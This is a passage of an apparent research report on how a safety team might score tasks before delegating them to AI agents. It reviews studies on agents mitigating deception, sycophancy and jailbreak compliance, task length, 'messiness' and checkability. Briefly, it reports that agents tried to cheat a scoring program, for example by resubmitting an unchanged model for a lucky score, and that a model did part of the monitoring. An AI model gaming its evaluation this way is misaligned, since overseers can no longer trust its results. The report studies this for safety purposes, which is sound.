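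A research agenda may take a month to write, and three experts could each spend two days judging it, which gives a ratio of 0.3. Their judgment would only be an opinion, though. Finding out whether the agenda was good means pursuing it for years, which takes many times as much work as writing it. A team can change direction later, but it can't easily recover the year it spent or the people it didn't hire, so the choice gets an R3. The agenda needs the same domains as the argument for deployment, apart from computer security.

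The other two rows have experiments behind them.

### Reducing a specified misbehaviour

In the Anthropic and UC Berkeley study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on mitigating ten misbehaviours, one at a time. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

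For each misbehaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and submitted it to a separate program for scoring. The program calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed on each of three to five benchmarks. It also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

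On all ten misbehaviours, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost all simulated conversations designed to provoke the misbehaviour. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the result didn't generalise. So the fixed measure was useful partly because it combined several tests, which someone had to choose and validate first.

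The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the misbehaviours. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents found a method that beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long cost roughly $130, at about $4 per agent per hour and excluding the cost of training the models, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. The comparison also favours the agents because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck probably raised it.

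This experiment supports a large gap, since a program can discard weak methods with little effort, though part of the improvement came from agents learning from earlier attempts. It also suggests that the task needs less autonomy than its length implies. A person might need weeks to try a few dozen methods, but the agents started a fresh session for each attempt and relied on written notes and shared results, so the hand-off length was a few hours at most.

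The task looks like what Doshi and Moore call a verifiable application, but Chen and colleagues also audited the process. A model read the code for each method before training, and another check afterwards flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 did much of this monitoring itself, so it may have missed some cases. The cost ratio of 0.1 assumes that a person needs about a day to check the winning method and its code, and two weeks to develop a method.

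The row would be very different if the task were making a model honest in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues stress that benchmarks are only proxies for behaviour after release, and that their methods may harm abilities they didn't measure. They also didn't test whether the improvements persist after extensive further training.

### Running an open-ended study

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a less defined task. They took research questions from two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting when a model's input data have changed. An agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power to write a paper on each question. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then reviewed the results.

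They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of hours of computation, and their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own. But the agents gave up on these hypotheses after small, weak tests. One agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

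The agents had plenty of feedback from a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance over about fifteen rounds and raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. In the misbehaviour experiment, an agent could see from the score whether a change had helped, but a list of twenty criticisms doesn't show which one requires starting again.

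Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the reviews point to a generator–verifier gap, but they note that a reviewer who rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. They learned something about f, how often the reviewer accepts bad papers, but nothing about t, how often it accepts good ones, so the score sheet lists the gap as unknown.

The cost ratio of 0.05 assumes that experts spend three days reviewing work that would take a person three months. That looks low for a task so hard to check. The reviewers had already spent months on the same question, and someone new to it might need weeks. A safety team without such an expert would have a much higher ratio.

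Ordinary peer review would be easier to arrange but is less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two committees of the NeurIPS conference reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and each would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Each committee therefore accepted about a quarter of the papers, so they would have agreed on 62.5% of decisions by chance. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.33.

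The worst step is R4 because the study in the score sheet ends with publication. An internal draft would be R1.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Some of the study's lead researchers are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves out of control, and they disclose this as a possible bias. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent had many of the same problems.

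### Combining the scores

A team that wants a ranking has to combine the columns, and how it combines them can reverse the order of two tasks. Suppose the team converts each column to a score from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most favourable to delegation. One task is to reproduce a published experiment. The other is to patch a flaw and install the patch on a live server, where the patch converts stored data to a new format and deletes the only copy of the original data.

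| | Patch and install | Reproduce an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 5 | 3 |
| Cost ratio | 4 | 3 |
| Latency | 5 | 4 |
| Domains | 4 | 3 |
| Length | 4 | 3 |
| Worst step | 1 | 4 |
| **Sum** | **23** | **20** |
| **Minimum** | **1** | **3** |

The patch ranks first by the sum of its scores and last by its minimum score. In the sum, a high score for a quick verdict offsets a low score for deleted data. The sum also gives checkability half the total weight, only because three of the six columns measure it.

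The index from Tomei and Klein Teeselink has the same weakness. They describe a simulated environment as a prerequisite for training, but they give all eight dimensions equal weight. A task that scored 1 for simulation and 10 for everything else would get an index of 87.5, even though training on it would be impractical. Data entry keyers, the highest-scoring occupation, average 76. Few real tasks have such an extreme profile. The paper's pass-or-fail test avoids this problem for physical work.

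Taking the minimum prevents that kind of compensation but is sensitive to rating errors. Suppose a task deserves a 3 in all six columns, and each rating is independently and equally likely to be one point too low, correct or one point too high. The chance that at least one rating is a 2 is 1 − (2/3)^6, or about 91%, so the minimum will usually be too low. Taking the minimum also gives a 2 for breadth the same weight as a 2 for reversibility.

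Chen and colleagues combined their benchmarks using a compromise, the geometric mean. If a method closes 90% of the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third, its ordinary average is 60% but its geometric mean is zero. This works because zero there clearly means no improvement. It works less well for rubric levels. On the 1-to-5 scale, the geometric mean still ranks the patch slightly above the reproduction, at 3.4 to 3.3. If the team relabelled the same levels 0 to 4, the patch would get zero and rank below the reproduction.

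Another option is to count how many scores pass a threshold. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) classifies a task as complex if it scores high on at least three of four dimensions: knowledge, clarity of goals, interdependence and context. A similar rule for delegation might require at least four scores of 4 or more. The patch would qualify with five such scores, and the reproduction would fail with two. Under this kind of rule, it doesn't matter which scores fall short, so a task with one disastrous property can still qualify.

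Separate thresholds avoid this by setting a limit for each column. If every score had to be at least 3, the reproduction would pass and the patch would fail. The limits can differ between columns, and each should reflect a decision. A team with one reviewer might set a strict limit on the cost ratio, and a team whose system covers only one field might set the domain limit at 1. However, a task just below a threshold may differ from one just above it only by a rating error, so tasks near a threshold are worth rating a second time.

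A task profile keeps all the scores and the raters' reasons, so the team can apply different limits to different decisions. Prunty and colleagues recommend using their suitability scores to choose tasks for a pilot, not to replace one, and the same caution applies here. The profile also shows what the team could change. In the example, the patch's only low score comes from the step that deletes the original data. If the agent stops before that step and a person makes a backup and approves the installation, the agent's part of the job scores at least 4 in every column.

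## Whether the scores predict what AI systems can do

Even a clearly defined score that raters agree on may not predict what AI systems can do. Task length is the baseline for comparison, because agents usually succeed less often on longer tasks. Another score improves a forecast only if it predicts successes and failures that length doesn't. If agents fail at uncheckable four-hour tasks no more often than at checkable tasks of the same length, a checkability score doesn't improve the forecast, although a supervisor would still need it.

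### How much length explains

Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time humans took on a task explained about 80% of the variance in the models' average success rates. But the models also tended to do better or worse than task length predicted on the same tasks, and these differences had an average correlation of 0.38 between models. Something other than length must therefore make certain tasks harder for many models, and a good score should capture it.

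Other benchmarks also support length as a predictor, though some measure it in commands or actions rather than human time. *TerminalWorld* (2026), which tests agents on work done by typing commands, attributes failure mainly to the number of commands in the reference solution. Human time is a noisier signal there because it includes waiting. A program may take an hour to compile, but the agent only has to issue the right command and wait. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) measured length by the number of actions in a reference solution, on 120 tasks from six families. Within a family, the average success rate of eight models was about 43 percentage points lower on the longest task than on the shortest.

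Task length predicts an agent's success less well when the agent has to use a computer the way a person does. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), agents failed often on 76% of the tasks that were hard for people, but also on 44% of those that were easy. Agents did take more steps on tasks that took people longer. *OSWorld 2.0* suggests that perceiving the screen and interacting with it cause additional failures.

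### METR's messiness score

Kwa and colleagues tried to explain some of the remaining differences with 16 yes-or-no "messiness" factors, which describe how real work differs from benchmark tasks. Two contractors and a researcher labelled the tasks, and each task's score is the number of factors it has. Seven of these factors correspond to properties discussed above.

| Property | Messiness factors |
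|---|---|
| Checkability | The agent has no ready way to check its answer; scoring isn't fully automatic; some scoring rules are hidden; the result must also be useful in ways the instructions don't state |
| Reversibility | The agent can't easily reset the task; an early mistake could permanently lower the score; success depends on a limited resource |
| Other | Real-life source; changing environment; unclear causes of effects; opponents that exploit mistakes; real-time coordination; self-modification; self-improvement; information seeking; novel situation |

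None of the factors counts knowledge domains, so the score can't show whether breadth matters.

On HCAST, which supplies most of METR's longer tasks, each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower than task length predicts. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variance that length left unexplained (R² = 0.251).

That is reasonable evidence that the total score helps predict performance beyond what task length predicts, but we can't tell from the total which factors are responsible, because a task that is hard to check and a task with an opponent each get one point. Kwa and colleagues warn that they chose factors they expected to trouble the models of the time, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it would with a neutral list. The relationship may also be weaker for later models.

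The mean score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. If the same straight line continued to a score of 12, success would be about 71 percentage points lower than on a task of average messiness and the same length. For most long tasks, that would put the success rate below zero, which is impossible, so the line must flatten at some point that can't be determined from METR's data.

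Transcripts of the runs fit the idea that checking matters. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to guess a hidden function using as few probes as possible. The agents often couldn't tell whether their answer was correct.

A small METR experiment shows that intuition about messiness can be wrong. The original task was to find a fact in a collection of files, and the prompt said the fact was in the "AR report". METR removed this hint and gave the files and folders meaningless names. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 also rose, from 34% to 50%. The report was actually called the "ARA report", so with the hint, o1 often searched for the wrong name, found nothing and guessed. Without the hint, it searched more widely. METR ran only about a hundred attempts, so chance could explain part of the improvement, but the results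 give no sign that the changes made the task harder for o1, as they did for people.

### Messiness and the trend

In *Against the METR graph*, an article in Transformer, Nathan Witkin argues that METR should have made the results on messy tasks its headline. In the results he discusses, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. He considers that half more realistic, so he thinks the usual graph of time horizons gives too favourable a picture.

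This figure doesn't isolate the effect of messiness, because messier tasks also tend to be longer. Kwa and colleagues report that success on messy tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025, so the newest models must have exceeded 30% on these shorter tasks by then. The longer tasks probably account for much of the low overall figure. The figure also comes from models that are now well over a year old.

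The rise was the same on cleaner tasks under an hour. METR found no sign that progress on the messier half of the tasks had slowed or stopped. It also analysed nine benchmarks covering science, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving, and found rates of improvement generally similar to its original seven-month doubling time.

Witkin doesn't accept the trend as an answer to his other criticisms. METR took its human times from a few people per task, recruited largely through its staff's professional networks and paid partly by the hour. If specialists would be much faster on the long tasks but not on the short ones, the time horizon would be growing more slowly than METR measured. He also identified 35 of the suite's task families and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks, so models may have memorised some of the answers.

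The criticism of human times weakens estimates of the time horizon much more than it weakens the comparison of messy and clean tasks. That comparison tracks success on fixed groups of tasks, and uses human times only to determine which tasks count as under an hour. Memorisation could be a bigger problem for the comparison. For example, if clean tasks are more often public, part of the apparent effect of messiness may come from memorised answers to the clean tasks.

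The two sides are partly answering different questions. Equal progress on messy and less messy tasks matters for forecasting because it suggests that the messy tasks in METR's suite will become feasible too. A team delegating work today needs the current success rate, and AI systems are less likely to complete a long, messy task than its length alone implies. Neither result covers tasks as messy as writing a research paper.

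### Very long tasks that an agent can check

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that the 50% time horizon is around 20 times longer on one class of software engineering (SWE) tasks than on METR's suite. These tasks are easy and cheap to verify and require few new ideas. He had previously expected a factor of about 4, and he now considers one well above 100 plausible. Twenty times the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 would be 240 hours, or six working weeks.

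Greenblatt gives two reasons why checkable tasks should be easier for AI systems. Developers can train models on them and use them to measure progress. A model can also check its own work during the task by writing tests and revising its program until the tests pass. An occasional bad decision then does little harm, because the tests reveal it.

The formula for recovery from mistakes shows how self-checking could have such a large effect. If an agent makes mistakes at a constant rate and repairs a share r of them, its horizon is proportional to 1 / (1 − r). Raising r from 50% to 97.5% would make the horizon 20 times longer, even if the agent still made mistakes at the same rate. This assumes that the tests catch the mistakes that matter.

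One of the two mechanisms can operate without the other, since a developer may be able to grade a task that the agent can't check for itself. For example, a developer can train a model using a hidden answer key that the agent can't consult while it works. Greenblatt thinks that agents do far better on tasks they can check themselves than on tasks only the developer can check, and that the further drop to tasks nobody can easily check is much smaller. If he is right, a checkability score should state who can run the check and when.

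Much of his evidence comes from his own experiments. He gave agents two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years, along with instructions that took him an hour or two to write. By his estimate, the agents completed 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code quality was low. He also cites a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. The factor of 20 remains one researcher's judgement, because he doesn't say what his two projects were and other people can't check his estimates.

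His results also suggest that checkability isn't enough for agents to do well. On an AI research task that was also easy and cheap to verify, they made only a few days' to just over a week's worth of progress. The task involved improving something people had already heavily optimised, and the agents were poor at finding and choosing ideas. Greenblatt adds that the horizon at 90% reliability is much shorter, and that most current AI research falls outside his class of tasks because the experiments are expensive or the work requires judgement.

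There is some independent evidence from Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR. An agent has to recreate an entire program without seeing its source code, and the new program's output must match the original's exactly, including on tests the agent never sees. Claude Opus 4.7 recreated gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI estimates that a person without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks. (The best versions failed one of 2,001 tests.)

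According to the benchmark's paper, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), agents scored perfectly at least once on 17 of the 25 programs. A single perfect run is a lower standard than succeeding half the time. On the leaderboard, which uses only the medium and large programs, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, at 56% (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

These results are strong evidence that agents can sometimes complete checkable software tasks that would take people weeks. They don't show how much checkability helped, because every MirrorCode task is checkable. An agent might do almost as well on equally long tasks without tests, although Greenblatt's account predicts that it wouldn't.

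Memorisation and familiarity could also explain the agents' successes. The models have probably seen the original programs' code in training. But agents recreated several programs for which Epoch AI found no sign of memorisation, and failed to recreate some for which it found signs, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the successes. Familiarity with this general kind of work is harder to rule out. Similarly, *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of the tasks in METR's own suite that take people an hour or more are security competitions and machine learning problems of the kind that AI companies deliberately train on.

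Horizons can also differ between task sets that a program can grade. *WeirdML time horizons* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours on a set of machine learning tasks, roughly three times METR's figure. Language models estimated how long those tasks would take humans, so the difference may come from the tasks, the estimates or both. Comparing two task sets is therefore a weak way to measure the effect of one property.

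### Testing the factors one at a time

A better approach is to compare tasks within one set. In 2026, a researcher did this with METR's HCAST tasks and its longer machine learning tasks. GPT-5.4 explored each task's environment with the tools an agent would have, then rated the task on about 25 factors, nearly all yes-or-no. The factors included whether an agent could easily check its exact score, whether it could easily reset after a mistake, and whether experts could hand the work over after a tenth of the usual time. Others combined several conditions to approximate Greenblatt's class.

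The analysis compared these ratings with a residual:

residual = success rate predicted from length − actual success rate.

Suppose an agent's curve predicts 80% success on 30-minute tasks, but the agent succeeds in only 60% of its attempts at one of them. The residual is 0.20, so the task is harder for the agent than its length suggests. The researcher averaged the residuals of four models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

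The result was almost entirely negative. The three factors that the researcher had named in advance as most promising had small effects, one of them in the wrong direction. In a wider set, also chosen in advance, only one factor had a significant effect in the expected direction, namely whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew. That effect was barely significant on one of the three statistical measures.

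The researcher used a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter as the number of tests grows. With 25 unrelated factors that have no effect, each tested with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 72%. The correction lowers the chance for each test from 5% to 0.2%. It is too strict when factors overlap, as many of these do, but few of the factors were significant even without the correction.

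METR's earlier result looks much stronger, but the two may be compatible. An R² of 0.251 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between messiness and unexpected failure. The total of sixteen independent factors with equal variance could reach that correlation even if each factor's own correlation were only 0.125, because the correlation of the sum grows with the square root of the number of factors. The newer analysis covered roughly 160 tasks, assuming METR's suite still contains its original 66 very short ones, which the researcher left out. With 160 tasks and the correction for 25 tests, a single factor would need a correlation of about 0.23 to be statistically significant. A team might therefore get a useful forecast from a total even when it can't show that any one factor matters. The change from human raters to a model, and from older agents to newer ones, could also explain part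 of the difference.

The researcher still believes that agents are much better at some kinds of tasks than others, and gives several reasons for caution about the negative result. The main one is that the suite covers a narrow range of tasks, which can hide a real effect. A program can grade every task, and most involve software, machine learning or security. Even a task that scored badly for checkability was easy to check compared with an argument that a model is safe.

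The measurements were also noisy. Some factors had vague definitions, and GPT-5.4 had to judge how much new thinking a task required without reference solutions. Yes-or-no ratings discard differences of degree. Errors in the human times carry over into the residuals, and an agent that cheated got a zero even if it could have solved the task honestly. The analysis is therefore weak evidence against checkability and reversibility as predictors in general, but stronger evidence that these ratings add little to a forecast within METR's suite.

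### Whether poor attempts make a task look uncheckable

So far, this report has treated each task's checkability as fixed. An experiment from August 2026 gives reason to doubt this for tasks that models can't yet do. Its author asked 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. In the original, two programs, one of which is lying, argue about which digit an image contains. Each reveals pixels to persuade a judge that sees only six of the image's pixels.

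Each model made three attempts, and the author counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when judged as a whole, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, about three years earlier.

The author first concludes that a pass-or-fail verdict can hide steady progress. For example, a model that has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of 14 requirements meets all of them in 4% of attempts. At 95% per requirement, it meets all of them in 49% of attempts, so a modest improvement on every part of the work can look like a sudden new ability.

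The second conclusion is that a task may look uncheckable only because nobody can tell the available attempts apart. The author argues that the attempts in 2023 were so far from correct that a check could hardly have distinguished them, so the task would have looked unsuitable for reinforcement learning. This is plausible for training, since a model learns little from attempts that all get the same score. But a supervisor in 2023 could have seen quickly and correctly that the attempts had failed, so the task was already easy to check for the purpose of deciding whether to use a result.

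The author's own list also separated some of the early models. The earliest attempts had too little partial success to reward, and how much they had depends on the model and on how finely someone grades the work. Calling this a lack of checkability is misleading without saying whether the check is for training or for supervision.

Better attempts can also be harder to check. GPT-4 Turbo replaced the most difficult parts with placeholders, which a reader of the code could easily spot. Some attempts by later models looked mostly correct but lacked a minus sign on the liar's turns, so the two programs cooperated instead of competing. This matches Zhou and colleagues' finding that verifiers miss more of the mistakes that strong generators make.

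The argument is weakest for open-ended research. Someone can list what a correct reproduction must contain because the method is already published, but no comparable list exists for choosing a research agenda. The two NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same papers agreed only modestly. People wrote those papers, and many of the papers were competent, so poor attempts can't be the main reason for the disagreement.

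The experiment covered only one task, and the results could depend on how its author chose the 14 requirements. It still gives teams a reason to repeat some ratings. If a team marked a task as uncheckable after seeing only hopeless attempts, it should rate the task again using a newer model's attempts and a list of separate requirements. If experts still can't agree on which attempts are better, the problem is probably the task or the standard of success.

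### Which scores have support

The evidence is strongest for length and quite limited for the other scores.

| Score | Support as a predictor of success | Range of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence length | Strong for averages, weak for a single task | Mostly software, machine learning and security tasks that take people from seconds to about a day |
| Total messiness | Moderate, after allowing for length | METR tasks with scores from 0 to 8 |
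| Checkability | Suggestive for very long tasks; almost no effect within METR's suite | Software tasks that a program can grade |
| Reversibility | No clear effect by itself | METR's suite |
| Number of domains | Untested; ADeLe's levels predict success, but they measure depth | Text questions from 20 benchmarks |

A team can therefore use a task's length and messiness to estimate whether an agent will complete a software patch. It has no comparable basis for estimating whether an agent can write a sound argument that a model is safe to deploy, because none of the studies here covers that kind of task.

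An experiment with two versions of the same task could test checkability more directly. A team could take 50 programming tasks that come with test suites, let an agent run the tests in one version and hide them in the other, and grade both versions the same way. Eight attempts at each version would take 800 runs and require no new human timings. Because the work would otherwise be identical, any difference in success would come from the agent's ability to check its work. The experiment would not measure how much developers gain by training on checkable tasks, since the same trained model would attempt both versions.

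## Whether the three properties vary independently

Hiding the tests from an agent changes only one property of a task. But the tasks on a safety team's list differ in several properties at once, so the team also needs to know how the properties are related.

"Independent" can mean that a task could score high on one property and low on another, that the scores are unrelated across the tasks people actually do, or that changing one property leaves the others as they were. Height and foot size, for example, are independent in the first sense, because a tall person can have small feet. They are not independent in the second, because taller people usually have bigger feet. They are independent in the third, because changing the size of someone's feet would not change their height.

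### Eight combinations

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* treats two dimensions as conceptually redundant if nobody could construct an item that is high on one and low on the other. By that test, checkability, breadth and required autonomy are distinct, because every combination of high and low has at least one example. In the table, a task is checkable if a competent checker can judge it reliably with little work, and broad if it draws on at least four domains. The table uses length as a proxy for required autonomy, and a task is long if it would take a person more than a week.

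| Checkable | Broad | Long | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Write a script that converts data to another format, given example files |
| Yes | No | Yes | Reimplement a program so that it passes the original's test suite |
| Yes | Yes | No | Fill in a general-knowledge crossword that has a published solution |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Land a probe on the Moon |
| No | No | No | Judge whether a two-page conceptual argument is sound |
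| No | No | Yes | Develop a theory of how models come to deceive |
| No | Yes | No | Advise in an afternoon whether a proposed AI law would prevent accidents |
| No | Yes | Yes | Write the argument that a system is safe to deploy |

The data-conversion script, one of the tasks Kwa and colleagues used, takes people about an hour. Judging the conceptual argument could take less time, since the answer is yes or no. But two experts may disagree, and neither can run a test to show that the other is wrong.

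Reimplementing a program can take months, like the very long tasks in Greenblatt's experiments, yet a computer can run the tests in minutes. The task's hand-off length may be only a few days, so it would not count as long by that measure.

Examples of work that is checkable, broad and long are the hardest to find. Anyone can tell whether a probe has landed, but each attempt uses up a probe. Office work might supply examples that are easier to repeat. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) describes 16,665 tasks from a range of professional domains, each with its own criteria for success. However, the individual tasks in a varied collection can be narrow. Each verdict also depends partly on a model's judgment, because a language model scores the open-ended criteria from 0 to 10.

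The combinations also occur when tasks are scored on reversibility instead of length. Paying an invoice is a narrow task and the amount is easy to check, but a mistaken payment may be hard to recover.

### What links the properties

Longer work tends to take more effort to check, because a reviewer has more to read and mistakes could be in more places. But checking effort doesn't necessarily rise relative to the effort of doing the work, since the work itself also takes longer.

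Broader work has fewer competent checkers, and its answer key can also be harder to write. *VADE* (2026), which describes a system for generating agent tasks from professional sources, gives an example from banking. An independent solver had reproduced the expected answer to a question, but the hidden scoring rejected a different answer that a permitted source explicitly supported. The solver had seen only the evidence that the task's creators selected, so it could not have noticed the second answer. The difficulty came from the range of sources rather than the range of knowledge domains, but a question that spans several fields carries the same risk.

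Irreversible steps can't be checked by trying them first. Without a staging copy of a database, for example, an engineer has to predict what a conversion script will do by reading it, which takes longer than a trial run and misses more problems. Reversibility and checkability can be closely connected, as in METR's messiness factor "resource limited", whose examples include a task that allows only a limited number of queries to a verifier. Each query uses up a resource that the agent can't get back and is also one of its few chances to check its work. A rater who marks such a task down for both properties counts the same limit twice.

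Breadth can also make work longer, because specialists have to explain their results to one another and wait for replies.

### How checkpoints weaken the link

Long work doesn't have to be hard to check or demand much autonomy. The agent from the earlier example is right 99% of the time at each step, so it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. Suppose a perfect check follows every ten steps, and the agent goes back to the last checkpoint whenever the check finds an error.

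A block of ten steps succeeds with probability 0.99^10, or about 0.904, so the agent needs 1 / 0.904 ≈ 1.106 attempts per block on average. The whole job then takes

10 blocks × 10 steps × 1.106 ≈ 111 steps.

| Arrangement | Chance that the final result is right | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 37% | 100 |
| One perfect check at the end, starting over after a failure | 100% | 273 |
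| A perfect check and reset after every ten steps | 100% | 111 |
| The same, but the check misses half of the faulty blocks | 60% | 105 |

The calculation leaves out the work of checking, and the third arrangement needs about eleven checks. It also assumes that the agent's mistakes are random. An agent that misunderstands a block may fail it every time and so never finish.

The imperfect check saves a few steps only because it misses some faulty blocks. Irreversible steps also limit how much checking can help. If the last step of every block can't be undone, the agent can check and redo the other nine steps, but each last step still has a 1% chance of being wrong. Even with perfect checks, the job then succeeds only about 90% of the time (0.99^10).

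Checkability and required autonomy aren't causally independent, even though one can vary without the other in principle. A team that writes tests for intermediate results makes a task more checkable and also reduces the autonomy it requires, because with good checkpoints the agent works alone for ten steps at a time instead of a hundred.

Changing length alone may have less effect. *VADE* took tasks that a model had already solved and added layers of reasoning, each using the result of the one before. In 12 runs on six of these longer tasks, the model always reached the correct core conclusion, although its solving time on one task rose from 188 to 297 seconds. The experiment was small, and it measured whether the model succeeded, not how hard the results were to check. Lengthening a task cleanly also seems difficult, since only 11 of 59 designs in the larger round passed a review of their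 structure.

### Correlations across tasks

The most direct evidence on real work comes from Tomei and Klein Teeselink, whose rubric includes dimensions close to checkability, breadth and length. The table gives correlations across the 10,045 O*NET tasks that people can do mainly digitally. A high score means that a task is easy to check (checkability), uniform and narrow (breadth), or short (length).

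| | Variability and breadth | Sequential depth |
|---|---|---|
| Verification method | About 0.8 | About 0.8 |
| Feedback | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Tangibility of the output | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Sequential depth | 0.78 | – |

Tasks scored as checkable also tend to be scored as narrow and short. In a principal component analysis, which computes the weighted sums of the scores that capture the most variation, one sum accounts for 69.0% of the variation in all eight dimensions. A second accounts for 13.2% and mostly reflects whether software can do the work without a graphical interface.

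The correlations may be weaker evidence for a single scale than they appear, because one language model gave all eight scores in a single request, with instructions to reason about the task as a whole first. Every scale also ran from infeasible to ideal for reinforcement learning, so the model may have formed one overall impression and repeated it eight times. The breadth dimension includes variability between instances, so its correlations may have little to do with the number of domains. The rubric has no dimension for reversibility.

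Agarwal and colleagues found similar correlations in another set of O*NET ratings. Their scores for cognitive demand, complexity and decision making had rank correlations above 0.75 with one another and below −0.61 with routineness. Two components explained 82.3% of the variation in all seven of their scores. The correlation between complexity and decision making is loosely relevant to breadth and autonomy, because complexity includes the variety of skills a task needs and decision making includes independence in making decisions. However, the seven scores are averages, and the study doesn't report the correlation between skill variety and independence themselves. None of the seven measures checkability, and again one model did all the ratings.

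*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports generally low or moderate correlations between the ADeLe scales, with only two above 0.8. Volume, based on the logarithm of human working time, correlates highly with the other demands. The knowledge scales sometimes correlate negatively with one another, as one would expect if many test questions each focus on a single field. The study doesn't report a correlation between any two of the three properties, because ADeLe has no scale for checkability and the researchers didn't count domains. They also warn that the correlations depend on their choice of benchmarks.

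Kwa and colleagues found that messier tasks tend to be longer and that very few short tasks have a high messiness score. They show this in a graph but don't report a correlation coefficient or say how length relates to the separate factors for checkability and reversibility.

Wang and colleagues counted both the domains and the workflow steps in benchmark tasks. They found that 77.1% of the tasks involve more than one domain but only 8.5% involve more than three. They analysed domains and steps separately and didn't report a correlation between them, which could provide a fairly direct test of whether broad tasks are longer.

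Counting can avoid the problem of a rater's overall impression. *Interlock* (2026) compares the number of separate criteria that an outcome must meet with the length of agents' runs on 3,278 generated tasks. The rank correlation was 0.34 when length was measured by the amount of text and 0.36 when it was measured by the number of turns the agent took. Tasks with longer runs tended to have more criteria, but the relationship was much weaker than in the O*NET ratings. The number of criteria only partly determines the time needed to check an outcome, since one criterion may take a second to check and another an hour.

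A long input doesn't imply long work, either. *Beyond Context Length* (2026), a study of 6,550 questions about long texts, found that the length of the text had almost no correlation with the depth of reasoning a question required (−0.01) and a weak negative correlation with the scope of the evidence (−0.24). A rater who guesses a task's sequence length from the size of its files could be far off.

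Checkable tasks probably tend to be shorter, and perhaps narrower, but the strength of the relationship is uncertain. The correlations near 0.8 come from single models rating everything, and those near 0.35 from a partial measure of checkability. None of these studies had separate raters score the three properties for the same tasks.

### Four distortions

A reported correlation can be far from the true one even when the arithmetic is right.

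**Restricted range.** A correlation usually shrinks when a sample covers only part of the normal variation. If r is the correlation across all tasks, and u is the spread of one variable in the sample divided by its spread across all tasks, the sample's correlation is

r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

If a sample has 40% of the usual spread in checkability, a true correlation of 0.6 between checkability and another property falls to about 0.29. This calculation assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter at every level of checkability.

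Benchmarks probably have this problem, because their creators need tasks they can grade. Wang and colleagues found that 1.4% of benchmark examples involved management and 0.3% involved legal work, and they suggest that creators favour fields where results are easy to verify. The ratings from Agarwal and colleagues cover only tasks that appeared in conversations with Claude, and half of the complexity scores lie between 7.2 and 8.6 on a ten-point scale. The study's correlations were high despite this narrow range, perhaps because the true relationship is very strong or because the model's overall impression of each task affected all of that task's scores.

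**Unreliable ratings.** Random errors in either score weaken the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other).

If each score has a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.42. Length can be unreliable even when it comes from a log. For all eight models in *TerminalWorld*, the number of commands an agent issued had little correlation with the number in the reference solution. Successful agents also used quite different commands, with a median overlap of 21.4%. A researcher who took length from the agents' logs could therefore miss a relationship that would appear in human workflows.

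These two distortions can compound. If the ratings in the restricted sample still have a reliability of 0.7, the correlation falls from 0.29 to 0.20. A study of benchmark tasks could therefore report 0.2 when the correlation across all work is 0.6.

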